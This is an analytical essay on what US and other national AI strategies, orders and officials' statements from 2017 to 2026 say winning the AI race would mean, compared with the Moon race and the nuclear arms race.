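# What national AI strategies say winning the AI race would mean

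## What a race needs before anyone can win it

The "AI race" is the common name for the competition among states to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, make the chips and data centres behind them, and use AI in their economies and armed forces. The United States and China are the two largest competitors, and the European Union, the United Kingdom and the Gulf states have strategies of their own. American officials speak most openly of winning. The White House called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race" and likened the contest to the space race. Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson, object in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that a race implies a finish line and that AI competition has none. They may well be right about the technology, but readers can still check what governments have said about a finish line in their laws, orders, plans and speeches.

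### How governments came to speak of a race

Journalists wrote about an AI race some years before presidents spoke of one. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for passages that treated AI as a contest, such as an arms race, a "Sputnik moment" or a battle for talent. The number of such articles grew over the period, but CSET's *Mainframes* puts the peak in their share of all AI coverage as early as 2015. The count includes rivalry between companies and covers only three English-language outlets, so it is a better measure of how the phrase was used than of policy. CSET also found that the people who used this language to press for change in the United States were mostly from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense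 Department, while those abroad came most often from the French and Russian governments.

The AI race between governments is usually dated to 2017. That year China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national AI plan with goals for 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history critical of the race idea, dates American fears of losing to that plan. Then on 1 September, in an open lesson for the first day of the school year, President Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will be the ruler of the world". More than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits the remark with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics.

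The best-known statement of what the winner of an AI race would get is Putin's claim that the leader in AI will rule the world. Writers often quote it without the rest of his remarks, as Kamphuis and Leijnen do at the start of *Here's what you need to know about the new AI 'arms race'*. According to the Associated Press report *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence will be the ruler* (2017), he also called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly over AI, and said Russia would share its know-how with other countries.

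### Tests, endpoints and kinds of goal

In a running race, the organisers set the distance beforehand, the first runner over the line wins, and the runners then collect their medals and go home. In a contest between states, somebody has to define the equivalents. A *victory condition* is a stated test, with a measure and a level, that decides whether a country has won. An *endpoint* is a state of affairs after which a government would say the race is over. Either can occur without the other, since a country may pass its test and keep competing, or a contest may end with no winner. A *post-race settlement* is the arrangement between winner, losers and bystanders that would hold after the race.

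The kind of goal a government sets also matters. A *positional goal*, such as coming top of the class, is defined by rank against others, so most pupils must miss it however well they do. An *absolute goal*, such as passing a driving test, depends on one's own level, so every learner could reach it. A *maintenance goal*, such as keeping a garden free of weeds, is never finished, even if the gardener succeeds every week for thirty years.

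Real aims are often both positional and maintenance goals. Staying top of the class is one example, because only one pupil can do it and no single exam finishes the job. A government that promises to "maintain leadership" has set the same kind of goal. A purely positional goal, such as coming top in one exam, can have an end, provided someone sets the date of the exam.

Six questions bring out what a strategy has and what it lacks:

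1. Who is the rival?
2. What is measured?
3. What level counts as won?
4. By when?
5. What does the winner get?
6. What happens to everyone afterwards?

With AI, even deciding what to measure is hard. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races between the United States and China, including races to innovate, to bring AI into the economy and to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses. They judge that the United States may be narrowly ahead in the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans, but that its position in the other four is far more precarious. On that account, a country could be winning one race while losing another.

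Some governments turn to published rankings instead, and many of them have made a higher place a policy goal. Chatham House, a British think tank, found these rankings to be poor scorecards. One of them, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, averaged ten equally weighted indicators. Having an AI strategy counted as much as the national rate of internet use, so a government could climb the table by publishing a strategy.

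### The Moon race

American officials compare the AI race to the Moon race, which had unusually good answers to most of the six questions because the White House had looked for a contest it could win.

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space. Eight days later, in his *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), President John F. Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". Hugh Dryden, the deputy head of NASA, assessed the options in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*. He saw "no chance" of beating the Soviets to a space laboratory with several people aboard, because their flights had already shown that they could do it. But a crewed Moon landing needed a large new rocket that neither side was known to have, and Dryden doubted that the Soviets had much of a head start. He gave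 1967 as a possible landing date and estimated that the space programme would cost $33.7 billion over ten years with the faster schedule, against $22.3 billion without it.

On 25 May, Kennedy told Congress that the United States should land a man on the Moon and return him safely to Earth before the decade was out. The goal had a measure, a level and a date, and anyone with a television could check whether it had been met. In the speech, reprinted in NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*, Kennedy also named the rival, the Soviet Union, which had large rockets and a lead of many months. The prize he named was the opinion of people around the world who were deciding "which road they should take" between freedom and tyranny.

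Read strictly, Kennedy's goal of a Moon landing was absolute, so the Apollo programme could still have met it in 1969 even if a Soviet crew had landed in 1968. Kennedy told Congress that he could not guarantee that the country would be first, and that the effort was "not merely a race". The *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, from November 1962, records him being blunter in private. He told NASA's head, James Webb, that this was "whether we like it or not, in a sense a race", and that coming second to the Moon would be "like being second any time".

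Webb resisted because he wanted the agency to pursue "preeminence in space", meaning science, rockets and satellites across a broad front. Kennedy answered that the government had claimed preeminence for five years and nobody believed it, because the Soviets had the big booster and the first satellite. He argued that a Moon landing would prove the point. In a letter to Kennedy after the meeting, which NASA has published, Webb still described the objective as becoming "preeminent in all important aspects" of space. The two men wanted much the same thing, but Kennedy had a victory condition, while Webb had a positional goal with no agreed way of telling when the country had reached it. Official language about AI leadership often sets goals more like Webb's than Kennedy's.

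Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon on 20 July 1969, which settled who got there first and whether the United States had met its deadline. But the Soviet programme continued. Its engineers launched the giant N-1 Moon rocket again in 1971 and 1972, and it failed both times. They had two more tests ready by 1974, but a new chief designer cancelled the project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yes, There Was a Moon Race* (1990).

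The losing side did not concede either. In October 1969 a leading Soviet scientist told reporters that his country had never announced any plan to send men to the Moon. The Space Review contrasts this denial with a cosmonaut's public statement in 1966 that crews were preparing for the trip. The Soviet Union did not acknowledge the race until 1989. Kennedy's speech did not say what would happen to everyone after the landing. The landing gave the United States no territory or power over the Soviet Union, and the two countries kept competing in orbit. That competition ended in 1975 when they docked two spacecraft together, which had not been part of the original goal.

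*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win" and that the story of a race for global dominance is told almost only in the West. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise finds that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

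The Moon race suggests some caution about such evidence. By 1963 much of Western elite opinion held that the race was a fraud, an idea Moscow later encouraged, but the Kremlin did order a landing for 1968. It gave that order only in early 1964. For more than two years after Kennedy declared his goal, the Soviet Union had rival design teams and no overall plan for the Moon. A government can therefore start a race before its rival has decided to compete. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the same concern about China, that talk of a race may compel it to join one.

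### The nuclear build-up

The first nuclear race had a clear test for winning, which was to build a bomb before Hitler did. The American and Soviet build-up that followed had no such test. Each side knew its rival and could count missiles and warheads, but no number of warheads meant victory, no date ended the contest, and neither government could say what it would do with a larger arsenal.

A country can have a rival, a way to measure who is ahead and an enormous budget, and still have nothing that would count as winning. Henry Kissinger, then the chief American negotiator, complained about this to reporters at a summit in Moscow. "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" he asked, and "What do you do with it?" *Strategic Superiority*, a hostile newspaper column that quotes him, replies that the United States held clear superiority from 1945 to 1968 and used it to protect its allies.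 That was a real benefit, but superiority was a maintenance goal, so the benefit lasted only as long as the lead did. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* describes the result of the arms race as a decades-long stalemate.

### How much weight a statement carries

Government documents on AI differ in how binding they are. Laws are the most binding because courts can enforce them, and they stand until the legislature changes them or a court strikes them down. An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. It has force within the president's legal powers, but the next president can cancel it, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI safety reporting in one of his first acts in office. A strategy or action plan states intentions, and in the United States it usually obliges nobody until an order, a law or a budget puts it into effect. The ranking varies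 by country. In China, a plan from the State Council directs the ministries and provinces beneath it.

Speeches and interviews rank lower still. Many people normally work on a president's prepared speech, and it commits the president politically, whereas an official in an interview may be giving a personal view. Putin's remark to the students did not oblige anyone to act. Two years later he signed a decree, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), which approved a national strategy and required yearly progress reports and money in each draft budget from 2020 to 2030. The decree is a better source for what Russia had undertaken to do, although far more people know the remark.

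Statements with more legal force are not necessarily more candid. Kennedy spoke most plainly about beating the Russians in a recording that had no legal force. The public could not hear it until August 2001, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting at the White House on Human Spaceflight*. An interview may likewise be the best evidence of what an official means by "winning" but weak evidence of what the government will do.

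Translation adds another difficulty, because a small word in a slogan can change the kind of goal it describes. According to Transformer, the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses and hints less than the English term does at a threshold that somebody crosses first. English accounts of China's 2017 plan also differ on its goal. Kamphuis and Leijnen write that China wants "to lead the world", which only one country can do, while Transformer gives the goal as becoming "a world leader" in AI by 2030, a position several countries could hold at once.

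## What American orders and strategies say the goal is

Since 2019, American presidents have set out their aims for AI in executive orders, memoranda and strategies. The first stated aim was to maintain leadership, and six years later it was "global AI dominance". None of these documents gives an end date for the race or describes conditions under which the government would stop competing. Only one, an advisory commission's report, specifies how large a lead the country needs, and its figure applies to computer chips.

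### Leadership, 2019 to 2024

Donald Trump signed the executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* in February 2019. The order calls the United States "the world leader" in AI research, development and deployment, and makes it federal policy to "sustain and enhance" that position. The goal is therefore to stay ahead of other countries. The order says leadership matters for American security and prosperity, and for shaping AI around the world to fit American values. It names no rival country, only "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" that might acquire American technology.

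Congress then wrote the goal into law. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, in force since 1 January 2021, created a federal programme whose first purpose is "ensuring continued United States leadership" in AI research and development. Congress set the programme to expire after ten years, in January 2031. The expiry would end a set of offices and research duties, but Congress attached no test of whether the country was still ahead.

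The word "winning" appeared two months later in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress in 2018 and chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The commissioners called the second half of their report "Winning the Technology Competition". They named China as the competitor and took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade.

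The commission also set levels and dates, which the presidential documents mostly lack. It wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and federal spending on civilian AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. The United States could meet both goals regardless of what China did. The target for chips was relative, because the commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in the most advanced microelectronics. A generation is one step in the industry's progress towards smaller and faster circuits.

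The commissioners' target of staying two generations ahead of China in chips comes closer to a victory condition than anything in the later orders, because it specifies a rival and a lead that engineers could check. But the United States would have to keep advancing as China did, and the commissioners did not describe a time when the lead would no longer be necessary. Their report was also only advisory.

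President Joe Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 again described the goal as leadership, but added a condition. Its first objective was for the United States to "lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", so a country that built the most powerful systems but could not make them safe would fall short. The second objective was to use AI for national security, and the third was to build a stable international framework for governing it, which partly addresses what would happen to other countries. The memorandum still described the danger in terms of rank, saying that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it moved too slowly.

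### From leadership to dominance

On 23 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Under its one-sentence policy section, the United States is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025).

The order keeps the two verbs Trump used in 2019 but replaces "leadership" with "dominance." A leader may be only slightly ahead, while dominance normally suggests a lead too wide for rivals to seriously contest, so the new word implies a larger lead. How much larger is unclear, because the order defines AI, by pointing to an existing statute, but doesn't define dominance.

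Read literally, the word "sustain" also implies that the United States was already dominant in January 2025. The goal would then be to keep that dominance rather than to win it. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for achieving the policy.

### The Action Plan's opening argument

Three officials signed the introduction to the Action Plan of July 2025: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, then his special adviser on AI; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. In a statement above the introduction, Trump says the country must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This is the strongest wording of the goal in any of the documents. Even if the country achieved dominance, the task of maintaining it would have no end point.

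The introduction says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compares this race to the space race and concludes that the United States and its allies must win this one too.

The argument has two steps, and the first is that a large AI industry lets a country set standards. Standards come in two kinds. Formal ones are technical documents that engineers and officials negotiate in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. A country with a big industry can send more experts and submit more proposals, but it still has to persuade other members. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio evidently know that size isn't enough, because a later part of their plan calls for countering Chinese influence in these bodies.

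The other kind of standard grows out of habit. When enough programmers have learned one company's tools and built products on them, switching becomes expensive, and newcomers adopt the same tools because everyone else has. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, benefits in this way from the software developers use to program its processors. The argument is most plausible for this kind of standard, because widespread use does attract more users. The plan applies it to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and treats them as strategically valuable because they could become global standards in parts of business and academic research.

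Even so, how far a habit spreads depends on how many people use the product, not on the size of the industry behind it. A country with fewer data centres but cheaper or freely downloadable models might set more of the habits. Rules can also spread without a large industry behind them. The European Union has no internet companies to match the American ones, yet firms worldwide have changed their products to comply with its privacy law because they want to sell to Europeans.

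The second step concerns the benefits. The plan's sentence could mean that standards produce them, as it is often read, or equally that the largest ecosystem produces both the standards and the benefits. The difference hardly matters for the economic benefits, since a company earns more from sales and licences if its products become the standard or if it is simply large. The military benefits are harder to trace. A widely used programming tool does not obviously make an army stronger. Better models, more computing power and officers who know how to use them might, but the plan deals with those in a separate part about military adoption. The opening does not explain how standards would help an army.

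Put to the six questions, the plan gives these answers:

| Question | Answer in the Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Who is the rival? | "Global competitors" at the start; China by name in later parts |
| What is measured? | The size of an "AI ecosystem", which the plan does not define |
| What level counts as won? | The largest; elsewhere, dominance that nobody questions or challenges |
| By when? | No date |
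| What does the winner get? | Influence over standards, economic and military benefits, and a "golden age" for Americans |
| What happens to everyone afterwards? | An "enduring global alliance" of countries that use American technology; no stated place for rivals |

The plan says most about what the winner would gain. The second and third rows come closest to stating what would count as winning, but they fall short because an "ecosystem" could mean companies, chips, electricity, investment, researchers or users, and the winner could depend on which of these is counted.

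America's AI Action Plan describes the United States as already ahead on several of those measures, and its section on diplomacy names data centre construction, computing hardware performance and models. If those leads gave the country the largest AI ecosystem, it had already met the test in the plan's opening when the plan was published in July 2025. But the plan doesn't suggest that the race was over. It urges the government to turn the advantage into a lasting alliance, so "winning" seems to mean staying first for as long as the technology matters.

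Trump launched the plan on 23 July with a speech declaring that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. He also signed an order to promote exports of the American AI stack, meaning the chips, data centres, models and applications that an AI service needs. The order's stated policy is to "preserve and extend" American leadership and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. This version of the goal is diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use. Progress towards it could at least be counted, though the order doesn't set a share of the world market that would be enough.

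### Supremacy, standards and speed

In late 2025, the race became a justification for other policies. Trump's (2025) order *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which he signed on 24 November, opens with the claim that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in developing AI. The Genesis Mission is a Department of Energy programme to use the national laboratories' computers and data for scientific discovery with AI. Trump compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

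One of the order's many deadlines gave the department 270 days to try to show its new computing platform working on at least one scientific challenge. Like Kennedy's goal for Apollo, this sets out something to demonstrate and a date to do it by, but it tests only the platform. The order does not connect that test to the race for dominance, so passing it would not show that the United States was any closer to the end of the race.

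Trump's order of 11 December on state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with the claim that "United States leadership in Artificial Intelligence (AI)" will promote national and economic security "and dominance across many domains". This makes leadership in AI a means to dominance in domains that Trump did not list, whereas in January dominance in AI had itself been the goal, with security as one of its benefits. Further on, he wrote that the country was in a race with adversaries for "supremacy", and that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win it.

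That order's practical purpose was domestic: it directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Because the race has no finish line, a rule that slows companies down can be called a threat to victory in any year, and that claim is hard to test. To judge how much regulation the country could adopt and still win, a state legislator would need to know how large the lead was and how large it had to be, and the order doesn't give either figure.

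The *National Security Strategy*, which the White House released in December 2025, uses calmer language about AI. It calls for American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, to "drive the world forward". It also calls for research to preserve the country's advantage in military technologies, and lists AI among those that will decide the future of military power. Both are goals of maintaining a position. The strategy harshly criticizes its predecessors for offering "vague platitudes" and failing to define what the country wanted, but its own goal of driving the world forward is open to a similar complaint, because no one could tell when it had been met.

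In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy that set out a military version of the goal. It told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to speed up American "military AI dominance". Much of the strategy concerns speed. Hegseth wanted military users to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and he judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their makers and users intend.

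Hegseth's strategy, unlike the civilian documents, addresses how long the race will last. He expected military AI to remain a race for the foreseeable future and concluded that speed would win it. These claims are hard to reconcile, because speed can keep a country ahead in a race with no foreseeable end but cannot end it. Similarly, the 30-day rule gives officials a deadline that restarts with every new model, so meeting it does not end the race either.

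### The order of June 2026

By the spring of 2026 the administration was worried about what hackers could do with the most capable models, and it had drafted an order that would give the government early access to them. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called the signing off. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes his explanation that he wanted to avoid any step that might "get in the way of that lead". The goal of keeping a lead thus affected a decision inside the government, since Trump weighed a security measure against the lead and treated any loss of it as a reason to stop.

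Trump signed a revised version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), begins by saying that the United States "continues to lead the world" in AI, and credits the industry's talent and the government's refusal to burden it with regulation. In the same section, Trump promises a cybersecurity effort that "enhances both our national security and our global AI dominance". The order gives no sign that leading and dominance mean different things. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the aim as making sure that the country "continues to dominate globally".

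The order's formal statement of policy is more modest than this preamble. It commits the government to work with companies to modernise and harden computer systems, protect American inventions from theft by adversaries, and cultivate advanced AI capabilities. A government could do all of that well while ranking second, and the binding part of the order gives little indication that the United States is in a race.

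The order does set a capability threshold, but it is unrelated to winning. The order directs the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-making, to help develop a classified method for testing AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The agency's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Developers can choose to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this part to create a compulsory licence.

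The administration may have reconciled the scheme with Trump's worry in May by making it voluntary, since a company that feared losing ground to a Chinese competitor could decline to take part. To find out whether a model was dangerous, officials ordered a test, named the person who would decide and set a 60-day deadline for starting the process. They ordered no similar process for judging whether the United States had achieved dominance.

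The order's dates are all deadlines for agencies, mostly 30 or 60 days away. It mentions adversaries only as a group that might exploit or steal American technology, without naming any country. It does not say how far ahead the United States is or should be, or what would happen once it was far enough ahead.

### AI becomes "super intelligence"

In September 2026 the administration changed its name for the technology it wanted to lead in from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". Trump had complained about the word "artificial" when he launched the Action Plan in 2025. A year later he told the United Nations General Assembly that the word made the technology sound fake, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence".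 "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

A week after the speech, on 29 September, he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old terms. The order applies only "to the maximum extent permitted by law", as the law firm Wiley notes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

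Specialists already used the word "superintelligence" for AI with far more than human ability. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the change as rebranding AI with an existing term of art. In the order, SI means whatever the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act defines as AI, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans. That definition has nothing to do with superhuman ability, and it covers film recommendation services and programs that forecast electricity demand.

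The change matters for working out what winning would mean. *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump has called the United States "the world leader in Super Intelligence". As the government uses the term, this is the same claim to leadership in AI that he made in 2019. It would be a momentous claim in the specialists' sense, since many of them regard the first superintelligence as the nearest thing the AI race could have to a finish line. A foreign official who read the sentence in translation could easily take it that way. The two senses get confused even in English. The IAPP, an association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, summarised the order as replacing "AI" with "superintelligence", in one word, above an article by Dickey, *AI by any other name?*, that correctly explains that the legal meaning has not changed.

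The legal definition may change. The order gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a definition of SI for Congress to enact. He also had to consider whether that definition should modify, expand or replace the current statutory definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November 2026. By 5 December the press had apparently not reported a proposal, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because Kratsios could have delivered a draft without publishing it.

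How Congress defines SI could affect the goal. If it transferred the old definition to the new name, leadership in SI would remain as vague as leadership in AI. A definition with a threshold, such as performance beyond that of human experts across most fields, would set a line in American law that a company or country could be first to cross, and the government could use that line to define winning. Nothing in the published accounts of the order suggests that Trump intended this. He said that the old name undersold the technology and that the new one better fitted its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

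Kratsios had used the new term in a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to Wiley, he presented advances in SI as an opportunity for growth, science and "national competitiveness", promoted American SI technology, and argued against new international governance structures that could hold back innovation. In contrast, one of the three objectives in Biden's memorandum was an international framework for governing AI.

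### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the renaming order, Trump published a two-page *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, signed by senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "Super Intelligence" in the title refers broadly to AI. The companies promised to keep internal controls on their frontier models, to monitor them and fix faults, to let independent assessors review those processes, and to have their boards oversee risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

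Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (quoted in Mills), but it cannot be legally enforced. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

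The commitments are about how companies should behave while they compete. They are also absolute goals, so all six companies could keep every promise, and so could a Chinese company that made the same ones. In that respect the accord resembles the parts of the June order that define tasks and name the people responsible for them. The order also states the aim of dominance, but it defines no tasks for that aim and names no one responsible for it.

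A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is to lead it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Putting the head of the intelligence agencies in charge suggests that the White House increasingly sees AI as a security matter. The force also brings together very senior officials who could decide how large a lead the United States needs, if Trump asked them to.

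## How American officials would know they had won

In speeches and interviews, officials were more specific about winning than the orders and strategies were, and several named something an observer could try to measure. Their disagreement over what to measure has practical effects, because the United States gains by selling AI chips to China under some of these measures and by refusing to under others.

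### A share of the world market

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, gave the most precise answer at a Washington conference on 10 June 2025. He said Trump had instructed him that the country "has to win the AI race". MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported him saying that if American technology made up "say, 80 percent of global compute" in five years, "that means that we won". Compute is the processing power that AI models run on.

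Sacks's 80% standard comes close to a victory condition because it has a measure, a level and, read literally, a date of June 2030. The word "say" suggests that he chose 80% as an illustration, and he did not explain why 75% would fall short. Reaching 80% in 2030 also would not stop a Chinese company from taking customers in 2031. But someone could at least try to measure whether the 80% had been reached, which nobody could do for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance.

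The United States may already have met Sacks's test. Nvidia controls roughly 85% of the world market for the chips that train frontier models, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). That figure covers one company and one kind of chip, so it does not show the American share of the world's compute. It does suggest that Sacks set his threshold near the country's existing position, in which case his goal was mainly to keep that position.

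Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, used the same measure in September 2025. He described the race as a contest to get most of the world using the American AI stack and told an interviewer that "the metric is market share", but he gave no percentage. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) says he suggested tracking tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and adds that this would be very hard for Chinese technology.

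Even with perfect data, officials would have to decide which layer of the stack to count. Suppose a bank in Brazil runs Kimi, a Chinese model, on Nvidia chips. Its tokens would count as American if officials classified them by chip, but as Chinese if they classified them by model. Krishnan wanted the world to use both American chips and American models, but he did not explain how to count a customer who uses only one of them.

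Sacks used a different measure in July 2026, when a new version of Kimi became the first Chinese model to top a ranking called the Frontend Code Arena. He complained about bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A ranking of models by quality has little to do with market share, since a Chinese model could come first while American chips supplied 80% of the world's compute.

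### The largest possible lead

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had measured success by how far the United States was ahead of its rival. In a speech on 16 September 2022, he said the government had previously used a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in certain key technologies (Sullivan, 2022). Under such a rule, officials could allow the sale of older chips as newer ones appeared, provided that rivals stayed about as far behind.

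Sullivan abandoned that approach. He argued that some technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips, were so fundamental that the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also said that sanctions had recently forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment, so export controls could hurt adversaries as well as serve as a precaution.

Sullivan's new doctrine no longer specified how large the American lead should be. Officials cannot check whether a lead is "as large as possible", as they could with the two-generation lead that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had wanted, because one more restriction might always have widened it. The doctrine also counts any Chinese advance that the United States could have prevented as a failure, whereas under the sliding scale China could improve its chips every year without the United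 States losing anything, as long as American chips improved as fast.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more defensive version on 20 November 2026, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. He argued that American AI labs needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

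Officials who say what a lead is for could also say how large it needs to be. If the purpose is to stop cyberattacks, American defenders need enough time with a better model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get a model that can exploit them, and officials could estimate that time in weeks or months. Bessent gave no such estimate. Defenders would also need that time again with each new Chinese model, so his goal, like Sullivan's, is to maintain a lead.

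### First to a decisive capability

The *2024 Report to Congress* from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, proposed a goal with an end point. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The commissioners wanted Congress to give the executive branch multi-year contracting authority and money for AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to assign the project a high priority for supplies. All twelve voted for the report.

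Being first to build AGI is a goal defined relative to rivals, but it has an end, because only one country can be first and only once. That end would be hard to recognise. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are two different levels. A system that matched people in every domain but did not surpass the best mathematicians would reach only the first. A government could announce victory at one level while its rival kept racing towards the other. The commissioners set no date and did not say who would judge whether AGI had been built. Elsewhere in the same recommendation they wrote of "U.S. AGI leadership", which sounds more like staying ahead of rivals than building AGI first.

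Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put forward the idea, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover". He compared the project to both Apollo and the atomic bomb. Asked about the danger that humans might lose control of AGI, he acknowledged the risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. That is a reason to care who comes first, but it doesn't explain what the United States would do with AGI or what China would do after coming second.

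In August 2025, Sacks doubted that the technology would develop in a way that made coming first so important. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports his view that five American companies were competing vigorously on frontier models, and takes his main point to be that a single all-dominating model now looked far-fetched. He allowed that this could change. Much of the disagreement about how to measure winning depends on this forecast. If the first AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for the owner to impose its will on every rival, no revenue from chip sales could make up for helping China reach AGI. If competing models remain similarly capable, the country that sells the most technology may well be better placed than the one that was briefly ahead.

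### How one sale counts both ways

In the speech where he proposed the 80% test, Sacks also said he ideally wanted "a large compute differential between the United States and China". The two aims can conflict, because the test depends on who made the chips and the differential depends on who has them.

In a hypothetical world with 100 units of compute, 60 are in the United States, 20 in China and 20 elsewhere. Chinese companies made 15 of China's 20 units, and American companies made the other 85 worldwide. China now wants 20 more units.

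| How China gets the 20 units | American-made share of world compute | Compute in the US compared with China |
|---|---|---|
| It goes without them | 85% | 3 to 1 |
| It buys American chips | 87.5% | 1.5 to 1 |
| It makes its own chips | 71% | 1.5 to 1 |

If China would otherwise go without the chips, selling them to China adds 2.5 percentage points to the American share and halves the American lead in compute. If China would otherwise make the chips itself, the sale doesn't reduce that lead, and it keeps the American share almost 17 points higher. Disagreements about chip exports are therefore often about what China would do without American chips.

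Sacks saw the tension and asked for balance. He said he did not want advanced chips to go to adversaries, "but we also have to care about market share". An official trying to strike that balance would need to know how much of the lead is worth giving up for a point of market share, and Sacks did not suggest a figure.

### What the government decided

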